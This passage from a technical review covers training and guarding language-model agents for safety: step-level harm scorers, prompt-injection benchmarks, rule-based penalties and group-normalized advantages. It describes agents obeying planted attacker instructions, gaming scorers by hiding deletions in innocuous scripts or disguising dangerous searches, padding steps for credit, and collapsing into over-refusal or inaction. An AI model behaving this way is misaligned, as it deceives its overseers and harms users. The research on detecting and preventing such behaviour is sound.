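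The forecast becomes outdated as the policy changes. If the agent learns to open the configuration file before every deletion, the true risk after the account switch might fall from 0.40 to 0.05. The scorer still returns 0.40, so training discourages a step that has become nearly harmless. Underestimating the risk is worse. If a reward for speed teaches the agent not to open the file, the true risk might rise to 0.70 while the scorer still returns 0.40.

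The size of the error follows from adding up the old policy's cost advantages along attempts by the new policy π. The forecasts in between cancel, which leaves

$$V_C^{\pi}(s) - V_C^{\pi_0}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t A_C^{\pi_0}(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

If the new policy lowers the risk by 0.01 at each of 20 remaining steps, the frozen forecast is 0.20 too high. Small changes in behaviour therefore cause larger forecast errors in long tasks.

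A stale forecast can still be useful for a while. If the forecasts were accurate, an agent that always chose the action with the lowest forecast harm under π₀ would be at least as safe as π₀. To improve much beyond that, the developer would have to collect new attempts and retrain the scorer, which amounts to training a critic in stages.

A judging scorer doesn't go stale in this way, because whether a command deletes the database doesn't depend on what the agent does next. It can still become less accurate if the policy starts writing commands unlike those in the scorer's training data.

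### Judging tool calls before they run

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, trained a judging scorer called TS-Guard. It takes the user's request, the attempt so far and the agent's proposed tool call. It writes a short analysis and then gives three verdicts: whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to a prompt injection (an instruction an attacker has planted in material the agent reads), and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe. The training set has 2,193 steps with labels for all three. TS-Guard was trained with GRPO, with a reward of one third for each correct verdict.

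When Mou and colleagues counted controversial calls as unsafe, TS-Guard classified 84.8 per cent of steps correctly on AgentHarm, 95.0 per cent on Agent Security Bench and 91.7 per cent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-use tasks with prompt injections. GPT-4o scored 75.2, 65.8 and 55.7 per cent on the same benchmarks. TS-Guard's result on Agent Security Bench is the least surprising, because its training data included other parts of that benchmark.

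Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, wanted labels that isolate the dangerous decision. They had a language model plan an attempt with exactly one unsafe action and a simulator play it out. They then kept everything before that action and generated two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses the risky action and one in which it recognizes the risk and finishes the task another way. A further attempt uses the same tools in a harmless setting.

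For the disk task, this method would produce attempts that are identical until one deletes the database folder and another deletes old logs. Both use the delete command, so a scorer can't tell them apart by penalizing every deletion. Adding the harmless attempts raised StepGuard's F1 score, which reflects both missed dangers and false alarms, from 69.2 to 75.2 on one step-level benchmark.

StepGuard outputs a verdict of safe or unsafe, the type of risk and, where relevant, the unsafe step. Averaged over two benchmarks, it classified 84.8 per cent of steps correctly, against 84.0 per cent for TS-Guard and 81.3 per cent for GPT-5.4. After supervised fine-tuning, it had labelled too many safe cases unsafe, with an accuracy of 91.1 per cent on unsafe cases but only 69.3 per cent on safe ones. Standard GRPO narrowed this gap to 13.0 points, and giving more weight to the class with lower accuracy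 narrowed it to 8.0.

Both teams used their scorers only as run-time checks. On AgentDojo, a GPT-4o agent without a guard carried out the attacker's task in 56.2 per cent of attacks and completed 26.9 per cent of users' tasks. Stopping the agent whenever TS-Guard raised an alarm cut successful attacks to about 1 per cent, but also cut completed tasks to 20.8 per cent. When the agent instead received TS-Guard's output and could choose another action, attacks succeeded about as rarely and task completion rose to 42.8 per cent. This feedback reduced harmful tool calls by 65 per cent on average across the tests.

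With a different agent, Agent Security Bench attacks succeeded 7.0 per cent of the time when the agent was given the full written analysis and 26.0 per cent when it was given only the safety rating. A training reward is only a number, so these run-time gains might not carry over to training.

StepGuard reduced the average attack success rate on AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn, by 77.3 per cent, while task completion fell by 2.8 points. Task completion fell more on AgentHarm, from 70.9 to 52.8 per cent on harmless tasks, while the score for malicious actions fell from 22.8 to 3.4.

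### Predicting harm several steps ahead

DreamGuard, which Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, built around a small recurrent network, predicts harm. The network compresses the attempt so far into a state of fixed size and predicts the state that would follow the proposed action. From this predicted state it calculates one score for immediate harm and another for harm later on. The labels start from the first hazardous step of each recorded attempt, which a language model marked and two people checked. A step that comes k steps before it gets the label

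$$y = e^{-(k-1)/\rho} \quad \text{for } 1 \le k \le K,$$

and a step further away, or in an attempt without a hazard, gets 0. The constant ρ sets how quickly the label fades.

If we write γ for $e^{-1/\rho}$, the label is $\gamma^{k-1}$. This is the discounted cost still to come from the next state, if the hazardous step has a cost of 1. The score for later harm is therefore a cost critic's forecast, cut off after K steps, for the agents that produced the recorded attempts. (The forecast matches real frequencies only if hazards are as common in the training data as in use.)

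DreamGuard lets an action pass, holds it or blocks it. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds gradually, it intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3 per cent of unsafe attempts, an average of 3.6 steps early. It raised false alarms in 3.7 per cent of safe attempts. All the detection and false-alarm rates reported for SafetyDrift are multiples of 1/27, which suggests a very small test set.

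Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard only on SafetyDrift and kept the same alarm thresholds on other benchmarks. On AgentDojo, false alarms rose to 29.4 per cent. On ASSE-Security, a benchmark that covers data leaks and unauthorized access, DreamGuard intervened in time in only 34.8 per cent of unsafe attempts. An agent's behavior would also move away from the scorer's training data as the agent trains, though probably less abruptly than it does when the benchmark changes.

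In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, VANGUARD, to write its forecast in words. They generated attempts in a simulator and cut them off at important decisions. GPT-5.5 labelled each of the 75,180 resulting fragments safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, and summarized what happened next. VANGUARD learned to predict this summary from the fragment, then choose a label based on its prediction. The reward for a prediction combined its similarity to the true summary with the accuracy of the resulting labels.

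Xiong and colleagues used VANGUARD to block actions at run time. Across four benchmarks the average attack success rate was 39.7 per cent without a guard, 23.0 per cent with six other defences and 7.1 per cent with VANGUARD. Task completion on AgentDojo stayed at 68.0 per cent.

VANGUARD, which uses prediction, outperformed TS-Guard, which uses judging, by a wider margin on long plans. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time with TS-Guard and 5.4 per cent with VANGUARD. On LPS-Bench, which tests the safety of long plans for using a computer, the rates were 33.2 and 7.5 per cent. Without the prediction step, VANGUARD's rate on LPS-Bench was 21.1 per cent, so prediction accounts for about half of the difference there. VANGUARD's training data may explain much of the rest.

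Neither DreamGuard nor VANGUARD provided a reward for training an agent. Staleness is a smaller problem for a run-time guard because a deployed agent's weights usually stay fixed, but both systems' forecasts are still based on other agents' attempts.

### Safety scores in the training reward

Recognizing a risk doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid it. In Mou and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, GPT-4o flagged every unsafe step when it acted as a guard, yet as an agent it obeyed the attacker in more than half of attacks. The comparison is a little unfair, because as a guard it also flagged about 62 per cent of safe steps. But it suggests that an agent may already be able to judge a step and still need training to act on that judgment. Mou and colleagues also report that agents sometimes fail to use a guard's feedback.

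Training on step scores could connect the two, but little published work does this for the safety of language-model agents. Run-time guards are much more common, and Mou and colleagues leave training the agent and guard together to future work.

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2026) adds a score for intermediate steps to training. Its agents can search Wikipedia up to three times before answering. Access to search made the agents less safe. On harmful requests from the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark (RRB), a seven-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 16.2 per cent of the time without search and 29.1 per cent with it. Training the agent only to answer factual questions raised the rate to 32.4 per cent.

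To counter this, Zhan and colleagues mixed harmful requests into the training data. If the output is correctly formatted, the total reward on such a request is

$$R = 0.5\Big[F + 0.01 \sum_{t \le 3} 0.9^{\,t-1} v_t\Big].$$

F is −1.5 if the answer is unsafe. Otherwise, it is a helpfulness score from 1 (a bare refusal) to 4 (a full answer). The query score $v_t$ is +1 if the agent's t-th search query is safe and −3.5 if it is unsafe. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, judges both the queries and the answers. Each query score is assigned at the end of the query, before the agent sees that query's results.

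Its weight is tiny. Inside the brackets, an unsafe first query costs 0.035, while an unsafe answer scores 2.5 less than a bare refusal.

Training used PPO, so there was still a critic, which learned to predict the combined reward. The results below are for the seven-billion-parameter model. Helpfulness is the average score of safe answers across the three benchmarks.

| Training reward | Harmful, RRB | Harmful, StrongREJECT | Harmful, WildTeaming | Helpfulness | Searched, RRB |
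|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions only | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 2.56 | 72.8% |
| Full SafeSearch | 6.7% | 3.3% | 15.6% | 2.66 | 21.8% |
| Without query score | 10.2% | 9.5% | 23.8% | 2.48 | 41.9% |
| Without helpfulness score | 5.8% | 6.3% | 10.1% | 1.99 | 31.9% |
| Without either | 4.8% | 2.7% | 5.9% | 1.89 | 15.3% |

SafeSearch reduced harmful answers by more than 70 per cent on all three benchmarks, with no loss of accuracy on factual questions. A model with three billion parameters improved less on WildTeaming, a set of prompts written to get around safety training, where its rate of harmful answers fell from 88.6 to 48.9 per cent.

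Most of the improvement comes from scoring the final answer. Adding the query score to a reward that includes helpfulness lowers harm further and makes safe answers more helpful. Without the helpfulness score, adding the query score raises harm on all three benchmarks. Zhan and colleagues explain that an agent trained only on the safety of its answer learns to refuse and rarely searches, whereas the query score rewards it for searching safely. The agent trained only on answer safety, with no step score, is the safest in the table but also the least helpful.

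The preprint version, *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports even lower harm rates of 2.2, 0.2 and 1.9 per cent for PPO with the same listed settings. On WildTeaming, the difference between the two versions' full agents (15.6 against 1.9 per cent) is larger than the effect of the query score in either version, so the size of that effect is uncertain. Its direction is more reliable, because in both versions the full agent was safer than the one without the query score on all three benchmarks.

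The preprint also tests GRPO, with which harmful answers fell from 23.0, 20.0 and 78.8 per cent to 1.0, 0.5 and 0.6 per cent. These runs were less stable, so Zhan and colleagues used a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference policy and an additional stabilizing term. The results show that an agent can become much safer without a critic, but it's unclear whether scoring its intermediate steps helped, because Zhan and colleagues didn't run GRPO without the query score.

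Blocking unsafe searches at run time had a much smaller effect. When Zhan and colleagues blocked every unsafe search by the agent trained only on factual questions, its rate of harmful answers on RRB fell from 32.4 to 30.5 per cent. The model could still write harmful answers from what it had learned in training.

### Gains and losses compared with a critic

An external scorer is most useful before the first serious harm occurs, when a new cost critic may have had no harmful examples to learn from. A scorer built on a language model may already encode the fact that deleting a database's data folder is usually irreversible. Such knowledge can also cover dangers missing from the scorer's own training examples. Zheng and colleagues trained a version of StepGuard on only two sources of risk and tested it on six others. It classified 74.9 per cent of those cases correctly, compared with 49.6 per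 cent for the model it started from.

The scorer also works with any optimizer, though turning its scores into advantages without a critic takes some care. SafeSearch, for example, uses both PPO and GRPO. Developers can test the scorer on labelled steps before the run begins and, with a model such as TS-Guard, read the reasons for a verdict. A critic returns only a number, and its accuracy changes throughout the run.

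However, the scorer must run at every step. Eight attempts of 30 steps need 240 scores, which take 6 seconds of processing at DreamGuard's average of 25 milliseconds per call. GuardAgent, a guard that reasons in text, took about 250 times as long per call, so the same 240 calls would take 25 minutes if run one after another. Unlike a critic, which must be trained as well as run to produce forecasts, the scorer needs no updates.

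False alarms become a serious problem when harm is rare. TS-Guard's results on AgentDojo imply that it caught 89 per cent of unsafe steps and flagged about 7 per cent of safe ones. At these rates, if 1 step in 1,000 were unsafe, only about one flag in 80 would be correct. The real share of correct flags could be higher, because ordinary work contains fewer traps than a benchmark. False alarms spread evenly across harmless actions would mostly add noise, but if they were concentrated on administrator commands, the agent would learn to avoid those commands even when a task required them.

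Missed dangers are worse in training than at run time, because training reinforces whatever gets past the scorer. Suppose the scorer flags a direct deletion of the database folder but not a script with a harmless name that does the same thing. Attempts that use the script escape the penalty, so the script becomes more common and the scorer's error rate rises. The same can happen with any learned reward model, but a frozen scorer is not updated when the agent finds such a gap.

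SafeSearch may have gaps of this kind. Its judge's instructions describe queries about news, history or factual background as usually harmless, so an agent could learn to phrase a dangerous search as a historical question. GPT-OSS-20B's safety labels matched human labels for 89.1 per cent of 192 answers, but Zhan and colleagues report no such check for queries. They also had Claude Sonnet 4, which wasn't used in training, judge the answers again. It found 79 to 85 per cent fewer harmful answers from SafeSearch than from the agent trained only on factual questions, so the gains don't depend on the original judge alone.

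An external scorer also lacks information about the mistakes that the policy being trained tends to make. Suppose an agent often confuses two folders whose names differ by one word, and one of them holds the database. A judging scorer might catch the agent deleting the wrong folder, but nothing would prompt it to flag the earlier step where the agent copied both names into its notes. A predicting scorer trained on other agents would rate that step by how often those agents confused the names. A critic trained alongside the policy could learn that the step is dangerous for this agent, but only after the agent had deleted the database enough times.

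## Penalties attached to single steps and compared within a group

A step score, whether it comes from a learned model or a fixed rule, must still be converted into an advantage. Suppose a scorer gives −1 to the step in which the agent deletes the database folder and 0 to every other step. PPO would subtract the critic's forecast from the scores still to come. GRPO has no such forecast, so its designers have to decide which steps to compare and how many earlier steps the −1 should count against.

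### Normalizing all step scores and adding them up

Shao and colleagues proposed one answer in the paper that introduced GRPO. A process reward model scores every step of every trajectory in the group. The program pools these scores, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Each step's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from that step to the end:

$$A_{i,t} = \sum_{k \ge t} \frac{r_{i,k} - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

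If a group has four attempts of five steps each, and the only violation is at step 3 of one attempt, then one of the twenty scores is −1 and the rest are 0. The mean is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.218, so the normalized score is −4.36 for the violating step and +0.23 for every other step.

| Step | Normalized score, violating attempt | Advantage, violating attempt | Advantage, each clean attempt |
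|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.23 | −3.44 | +1.15 |
| 2 | +0.23 | −3.67 | +0.92 |
| 3 (violation) | −4.36 | −3.90 | +0.69 |
| 4 | +0.23 | +0.46 | +0.46 |
| 5 | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.23 |

Steps 1 and 2 receive almost the same penalty as the violation. That is fair for step 2 if it was the switch to the administrator account, but not for a harmless folder listing at step 1.

Steps 4 and 5 get a positive advantage in all four attempts. This bonus grows with the number of steps still to come, which the agent can influence, so it doesn't cancel out on average as a bonus unaffected by the agent's actions would. If one of the clean attempts had ten steps instead of five, its first step would get +2.04, and the first step of each of the other clean attempts would get +1.02. The agent could increase its credit by listing folders it doesn't need.

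Adding up the raw scores before comparing attempts removes this bonus. At steps 1, 2 and 3, the violating attempt's remaining scores add up to −1, and each clean attempt's add up to 0. Comparing the four totals at each step with GRPO's formula gives the violating attempt −1.73 at steps 1 to 3 and 0 afterwards. Extra harmless steps earn nothing, but the folder listing is now penalized as much as the violation.

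Shao and colleagues found that scoring steps worked better than scoring only final answers for a 1.3-billion-parameter model on two mathematics benchmarks. A learned model supplied the step scores, so the result is little evidence about a penalty that is nearly always zero. Shao and colleagues also warn that about 20 per cent of the labels in PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of reasoning steps, are wrong.

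### Penalizing only the offending action

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) replaces the learned scorer with a rule engine, a program that checks each action against fixed rules, given the state just before the action. If the agent runs a destructive command, the tokens of that command get a penalty. If it does something the rules require, such as checking a precondition, the tokens of that action get a credit. The outcome reward still applies to the whole trajectory.

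The method normalizes the outcome rewards and the step signals separately before combining them, so neither can dominate the other. In the disk task, the folder listing would get only the advantage for the final result, while the forbidden deletion would get that advantage plus its own penalty. The method does not pass step signals back to earlier steps. On a set of chained file-handling tasks, reaching the target success rate took twice as many attempts when the same step signals were added to the total reward instead.

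Li and Shi use a variance formula to explain when step signals help. Let O be the outcome reward, Φ the sum of the step signals in a trajectory and w their weight, so that the total reward is R = O + wΦ. Within a group,

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(O) + w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) + 2w\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi).$$

Before any scaling, this variance is the average squared advantage, so a group with zero variance produces no update. If all four attempts at the disk task succeed, Var(O) and the covariance are both zero, and the whole update comes from the step signal, as long as it differs between attempts. For example, if one attempt has a violation with Φ = −1 and the other three have Φ = 0, then Var(Φ) = 0.1875.

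A step signal can also cancel the outcome signal. Suppose two attempts break a rule and succeed, while the other two obey it and fail. Then Var(O) and Var(Φ) are both 0.25 and the covariance is −0.25. At w = 1, all four attempts have a total reward of 0, so the total variance is zero. Attaching the penalty only to the forbidden action avoids most of this problem, because the other steps keep their outcome advantage.

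Rewards for progress often have no variance. Li and Shi considered rewarding a software-repair agent for the fraction of hidden tests it passed. Two thirds of the 48 tasks had only one failing test, so the fraction was no more informative than success or failure. On the remaining tasks, a 30-billion-parameter model scored zero in all 156 attempts. Rewarding progress worked better in theorem proving, because a proof checker could count the goals remaining after each step. With this signal, a four-billion-parameter model reached a 90 per cent success rate after an average of 4.4 training iterations, compared with 7.0 without it.

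Li and Shi argue that penalties are more dependable because agents make detectable mistakes early in training. This is true of common mistakes, but a rare destructive command is missing from nearly every group, whatever rule detects it. Penalizing an earlier, more common step, such as an unnecessary switch to the administrator account, would give the agent more examples to learn from.

### Fewer destructive commands

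Li and Shi tested the penalty on TerminalBench, where an agent carries out tasks by typing real shell commands in an isolated container. The rules covered actions such as dropping a database or deleting a directory tree. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, five times with the penalty and five times on outcomes alone.

| Average per episode | Outcome only | RLVP |
|---|---|---|
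| Violations | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Task success | 0.122 | 0.097 |
| Productive actions | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations fell by a factor of 5.6, and the ranges of the five runs did not overlap. The agent also took about three times as many productive actions, so the drop was not due to inactivity. But it failed at roughly nine tasks in ten under both methods, so the experiment cannot show whether the penalty would interfere with a capable agent's work. Li and Shi list this as a limitation. They also do not report how many destructive actions fell outside the rules, such as a deletion hidden in a script.

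Results were better on simpler system-administration and customer-service tasks, with rules such as reading a file before changing it and not repeating a refused request. Agents trained only on outcomes solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every episode. With the full method, models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters broke no rules in almost all episodes, and task success stayed high.

Step signals can change behaviour even when every attempt fails. In a software-repair task, an eight-billion-parameter model solved essentially none of the bugs. Outcome-only training left it at about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout. With step signals, this rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in the other, and the model nearly stopped making untested edits and repeating failed commands. It still fixed no bugs, and part of the increase in productive actions is built in because the method gives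 credit for running tests and making edits.

Li works at Pine AI, a company whose assistant makes phone calls and handles customer service for its users. The paper presents such agents as the main application, but none of the experiments used live calls. According to the acknowledgements, a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the authors' spoken direction, so independent replication would be especially useful. The paper also has small inconsistencies, such as a main results figure whose heading gives three random seeds and whose caption gives five.

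### Why a penalty alone leads to inaction

If penalties are the only signal, the highest possible reward is zero, and an agent can get it by doing nothing. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. To test it, they trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems and penalized every proof step that caused an error. Success fell to essentially zero in all three runs. Adding a credit for progress fixed one run, but the other two still collapsed. Three signals without a penalty worked in every run. However, failed steps are a normal part of looking for a proof, so penalizing them probably discourages useful work more than penalizing the deletion of a database would.

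An outcome reward makes action worthwhile, but only up to a point. If an agent succeeds with probability s, commits v violations per attempt on average and pays P for each, acting is worth s − vP, compared with 0 for doing nothing. On TerminalBench, the agent trained on outcomes alone had s = 0.122 and v = 3.71. If the penalty were simply added to the reward, doing nothing would beat that behaviour as soon as P exceeded 0.033. The agent could do better still by working without violations, but it may find inaction first. (RLVP's separate normalization changes the relative weights, so 0.033 is not a limit for that method.)

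Li and Shi draw four design rules from their experiments. A developer should penalize specific, checkable actions and never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps. The outcome reward should remain the agent's main reason to act. Each penalty should come with a credit for the corresponding safe action, so that the agent learns what to do instead. The safe action must be one that the agent actually tries, and the rule must be hard to exploit.

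Their file-access task shows why the agent has to try the safe action. Before changing a protected file, the agent had to read an access-control file and request permission. Otherwise the change appeared to succeed but had no effect. The agent never read the access-control file, even when its prompt stated the rule, so a credit for reading it never applied. Every method based only on rewards ended with a success rate of zero. After a single demonstration of the correct procedure, the agent succeeded on every new instance.

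The full RLVP method therefore starts with a few scripted demonstrations and gradually removes the step signals once violations have stopped. If training then continues on outcomes alone, the model could return to forbidden shortcuts that raise task success.

Poorly chosen rules can also cause inaction. In a simulation of airline customer service, Li and Shi tried general rules such as confirming before a tool call. Within a few iterations, the agent learned to avoid the risky calls. Rules based on the airline's own procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, prevented this. They still didn't beat outcome-only training on average, because no rule could specify which permitted change the customer wanted.

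Li and Shi also had a 1.7-billion-parameter model judge its own steps instead of using the rules, and it completed no tasks. They call the rules decisive in every run of this comparison, but average task success with the rules was 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is consistent with one successful run and two failures. Both versions used penalties but gave no credit for safe actions.

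### Comparing actions taken from the same state

A rule engine can't say whether an action that breaks no rule was a good choice. One way to find out is to look at what happened when other attempts in the group were in the same state and did something else. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, do this without a critic and without sampling any extra attempts. Their method, GiGPO, searches the finished trajectories for identical states and forms a smaller group for each one. For every action taken from a state $s$, it adds up the discounted rewards from there to the end, giving $R_t$. The step advantage is

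$$A^S_t = \frac{R_t - \mathrm{mean}\{R : \text{actions taken from } s\}}{F},$$

where F is either the standard deviation of these returns or simply 1. GiGPO adds this, multiplied by a weight, to the usual advantage for the whole trajectory.

Suppose four attempts at the disk task all reach the same state after listing the folders. Two open the configuration file and do no harm. The other two switch to the administrator account, and one of them then loses the database, for a reward of −1. With γ = 1 and F = 1, the mean is −0.25. Opening the file gets +0.25 each time. Switching accounts gets −0.75 in the attempt that loses the database and +0.25 in the other, or −0.25 on average.

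So the method can identify the switch as the worse choice, and the folder listing is no longer penalized along with it at this level, because all four attempts included it. However, the near miss still gets a reward, and the averages become reliable only after many visits to the same state.

Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, the household text game, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows success rates in per cent. GRPO and GiGPO both used groups of eight attempts, and GiGPO used F = 1.

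| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | WebShop, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.1 | 90.2 | 67.4 | 75.2 |

The extra calculations took about half a second of a six-minute training iteration. These tests show that comparing actions from the same state can improve credit assignment. They measured only task success, so they don't show that the comparison makes agents safer.

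### How often agents return to the same state

ALFWorld suits the method because it has few rooms and few possible actions, and an untrained agent often goes in circles. Even there, estimates of how many states occur only once differ. Feng and colleagues report that fewer than 35 per cent of groups had a single member. *GAGPO* (2026) reports that 3.8 to 7.0 per cent of steps had no match, and *PGPO* (2026) reports 3.2 per cent.

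The figures are compatible, because a state visited many times counts as one group but many steps. If three states occur once each and seven occur eight times each, 30 per cent of groups have one member, but only about 5 per cent of steps lack a match. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) is harder to reconcile with these figures, because it reports that 30 to 36 per cent of steps in ALFWorld had no match. It may define a state differently, or its figure may describe groups instead of steps.

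A large group isn't always informative either. Feng and colleagues found that most groups late in training had six to eight members, which suggests that the eight attempts followed nearly the same route. If they all take the same action from a state, comparing their results shows only which attempt was luckier afterwards.

Matches are rarer in less restricted tasks. *KnowGPO* (2026) studied agents that search for information and counted two steps as matching if the retrieved texts were similar enough. Even with this looser test, 79.4 per cent of groups had only one member, and only 51.8 per cent of steps could be compared with another. An agent on a server would have the same difficulty, because command outputs contain times, process numbers and file sizes that differ between attempts. When no state recurs, GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

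The policy chooses its next action from everything in its context, so two attempts are in the same state only if both their current observations and their histories match. An agent that has read the configuration file and one that hasn't may see the same folder listing, but the second is much more likely to delete the wrong folder. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared GiGPO's step advantages with those computed from steps that matched in both current state and recent history. GiGPO's values were noticeably biased, though less than GRPO's. Few steps matched in both respects, and their groups were small.

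They solve this by calculating an advantage at several levels of matching and averaging the results, weighting closer matches more heavily. In one of their weighting settings, the weight is 1/6 for an advantage based on the current state alone, 1/3 for one that also matches the previous state, and 1/2 for one that also matches the previous two.

Other methods loosen the definition of a match to make more steps comparable. KnowGPO matches steps by the knowledge the agent has gathered. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), the agent writes a short structured summary before each action, and the program compares turns whose summaries agree on a few key fields, such as the pending action and the details already known. The paper notes that matching summaries need not be correct. For safety, missing fields matter as much as wrong ones. If the summary of a server omits the active account, the program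 will treat administrator and ordinary sessions as the same state.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DiDPO*, applied looser matching to programming. Two agents rarely make an identical edit, but parts of their edits often resemble each other, so the method splits edits into pieces and compares similar ones. The error of the resulting advantage is bounded by

$$\mathrm{MSE} \le O(L^2\varepsilon^2) + O(\sigma^2/m),$$

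where ε is the largest mismatch within a group, m is the number of pieces in it, σ² is the noise from the rest of the trajectory, and L limits how sharply the reward can change when the code changes slightly. Looser matching increases m and reduces the noise, but increases ε.

This trade-off is reasonable if similar code has similar effects. The commands that delete the old logs and the database are nearly identical but have very different effects, so L is very large and the bound guarantees almost nothing. A program that grouped the two commands would also average over the difference in their effects.

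### Harm that breaks no rule

A step penalty covers only the violations that someone has listed. Suppose the agent moves the database folder into the directory of old logs, then deletes the old logs. A rule that protects the database's original location would miss both actions. A rule that checks files before each deletion could catch the second step, but the move that caused the danger would still get no penalty. If the agent noticed its mistake and moved the folder back before deleting anything, the attempt would include a near miss but no listed violation.

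A trained cost critic could penalize the move in both attempts if it had learned that such moves tend to end badly. The rule engine doesn't predict outcomes, so the developer must already know which step is dangerous, as with a separate budget for risky steps. A rule against that step penalizes it just as much when it is necessary and safe, whereas a cost critic's penalty depends on how much the step raises expected harm in that state.

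Writing the rules may take less work than it seems. On their chained file-handling tasks, Li and Shi replaced the hand-written rules with three general ones, based on the environment's error codes and on whether a tool observes, changes, verifies or finishes something, and training was almost as efficient. But these rules encode good working habits, and you can't tell from a tool's category which of two folders holds the database. Li and Shi regard finding such constraints automatically as an open problem.

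Comparing steps from the same state can restore some ability to look ahead. The average return of the attempts that pass through a state is a rough forecast for that state, and a step can be credited with the change in this average from one state to the next. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses averages this way to score steps with too few matches for direct comparison, and borrows from similar states where necessary.

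When the method is applied to cost in the example of four attempts, the average is 0.25 before the switch to the administrator account. If both attempts that made the switch then reached the same state, the average there is 0.5. The switch would therefore get a blame of 0.25 in both the near miss and the disaster, without a critic or a rule. But this works only because the batch contained a disaster that passed through the same or a similar state. In a batch of eight clean attempts, every average is zero, even if an attempt in the previous batch lost a database.

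## How within-group scaling can magnify small step rewards

Step rewards let GRPO compare attempts at a task even when all of them fail, but the size of the update then no longer depends on the size of the reward. For example, if all four attempts at the disk task fail, and a small bonus for orderly work is 0.01 in two of them and 0.02 in the other two, the mean is 0.015 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Bonuses of 1 and 2 would give the same advantages, because their mean is 1.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5.

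If one attempt at each bonus level had succeeded and earned an additional 1, the advantages would be +0.99 and +1.01 for the successes and −1.01 and −0.99 for the failures. The extra 0.01 would then raise an attempt's advantage by only 0.02, whereas in the group where every attempt failed it raises it by 2, a hundred times as much.

In general, let C be the task reward that all members of the group share, $s_i$ the added reward and λ its weight, so that $R_i = C + \lambda s_i$. GRPO then computes

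$$A_i = \frac{\lambda\,(s_i - \bar s)}{\lambda\,\sigma_s + \epsilon} \approx \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s},$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the added reward and ε is a tiny constant, often about a millionth, that prevents division by zero. The weight cancels, as Han's safety multiplier did. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* derives the same result for groups whose answers all agree, and finds that the weight generally does not cancel in mixed groups. With only two attempts, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, nothing survives except which of the two scored higher.

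Groups in which every attempt fails are common when a task is hard. An agent that succeeds in 10 per cent of its attempts fails every attempt in 66 per cent of groups of four and 43 per cent of groups of eight.

### The promise of potential-based shaping

Adding rewards to guide a learner is called *shaping*, and researchers have long known that it can backfire. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles because it received a reward for driving towards its goal but no penalty for driving away.

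Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the reward

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from s to s′. The bicycle now loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out, so with γ = 1 a full circle earns nothing. Over a whole attempt the potentials in between cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, the return changes by −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every attempt from the same start.

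The same reasoning works from any later state. For every policy, the expected return after action a in state s becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). All actions in that state shift by the same amount, so the best action and every advantage stay the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

A cost critic fits this scheme. With Φ = −V_C, the shaped penalty for a step is

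$$-c_t - \gamma V_C(s_{t+1}) + V_C(s_t) = -\delta_t^C,$$

the cost critic's one-step error with the sign reversed. The switch to the administrator account costs 0.39 at once, and opening the configuration file gives 0.38 back.

The theorem allows a designer to multiply all rewards by one positive number, but GRPO scales each group by a different number, which depends on how the attempts turned out. This does no harm if GRPO compares only the total rewards of attempts and the final potential is 0, because the shaping then adds the same amount to every total and subtracting the mean removes it. But some programs normalize the score of each step separately. They can turn a gain of 0.01 at one step and a loss of 0.01 at the next into a strong push towards the first action and a strong push away from the second. The proof relies on the gain and loss cancelling when they are added together, and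 these programs never add them.

Rescaling can break other guarantees about rewards. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events using a proper scoring rule, a reward that is highest on average when the forecaster reports its true probability. Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation made the forecasts too extreme, though the model picked the right outcome about as often as before.

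### A reward for predicting the next observation

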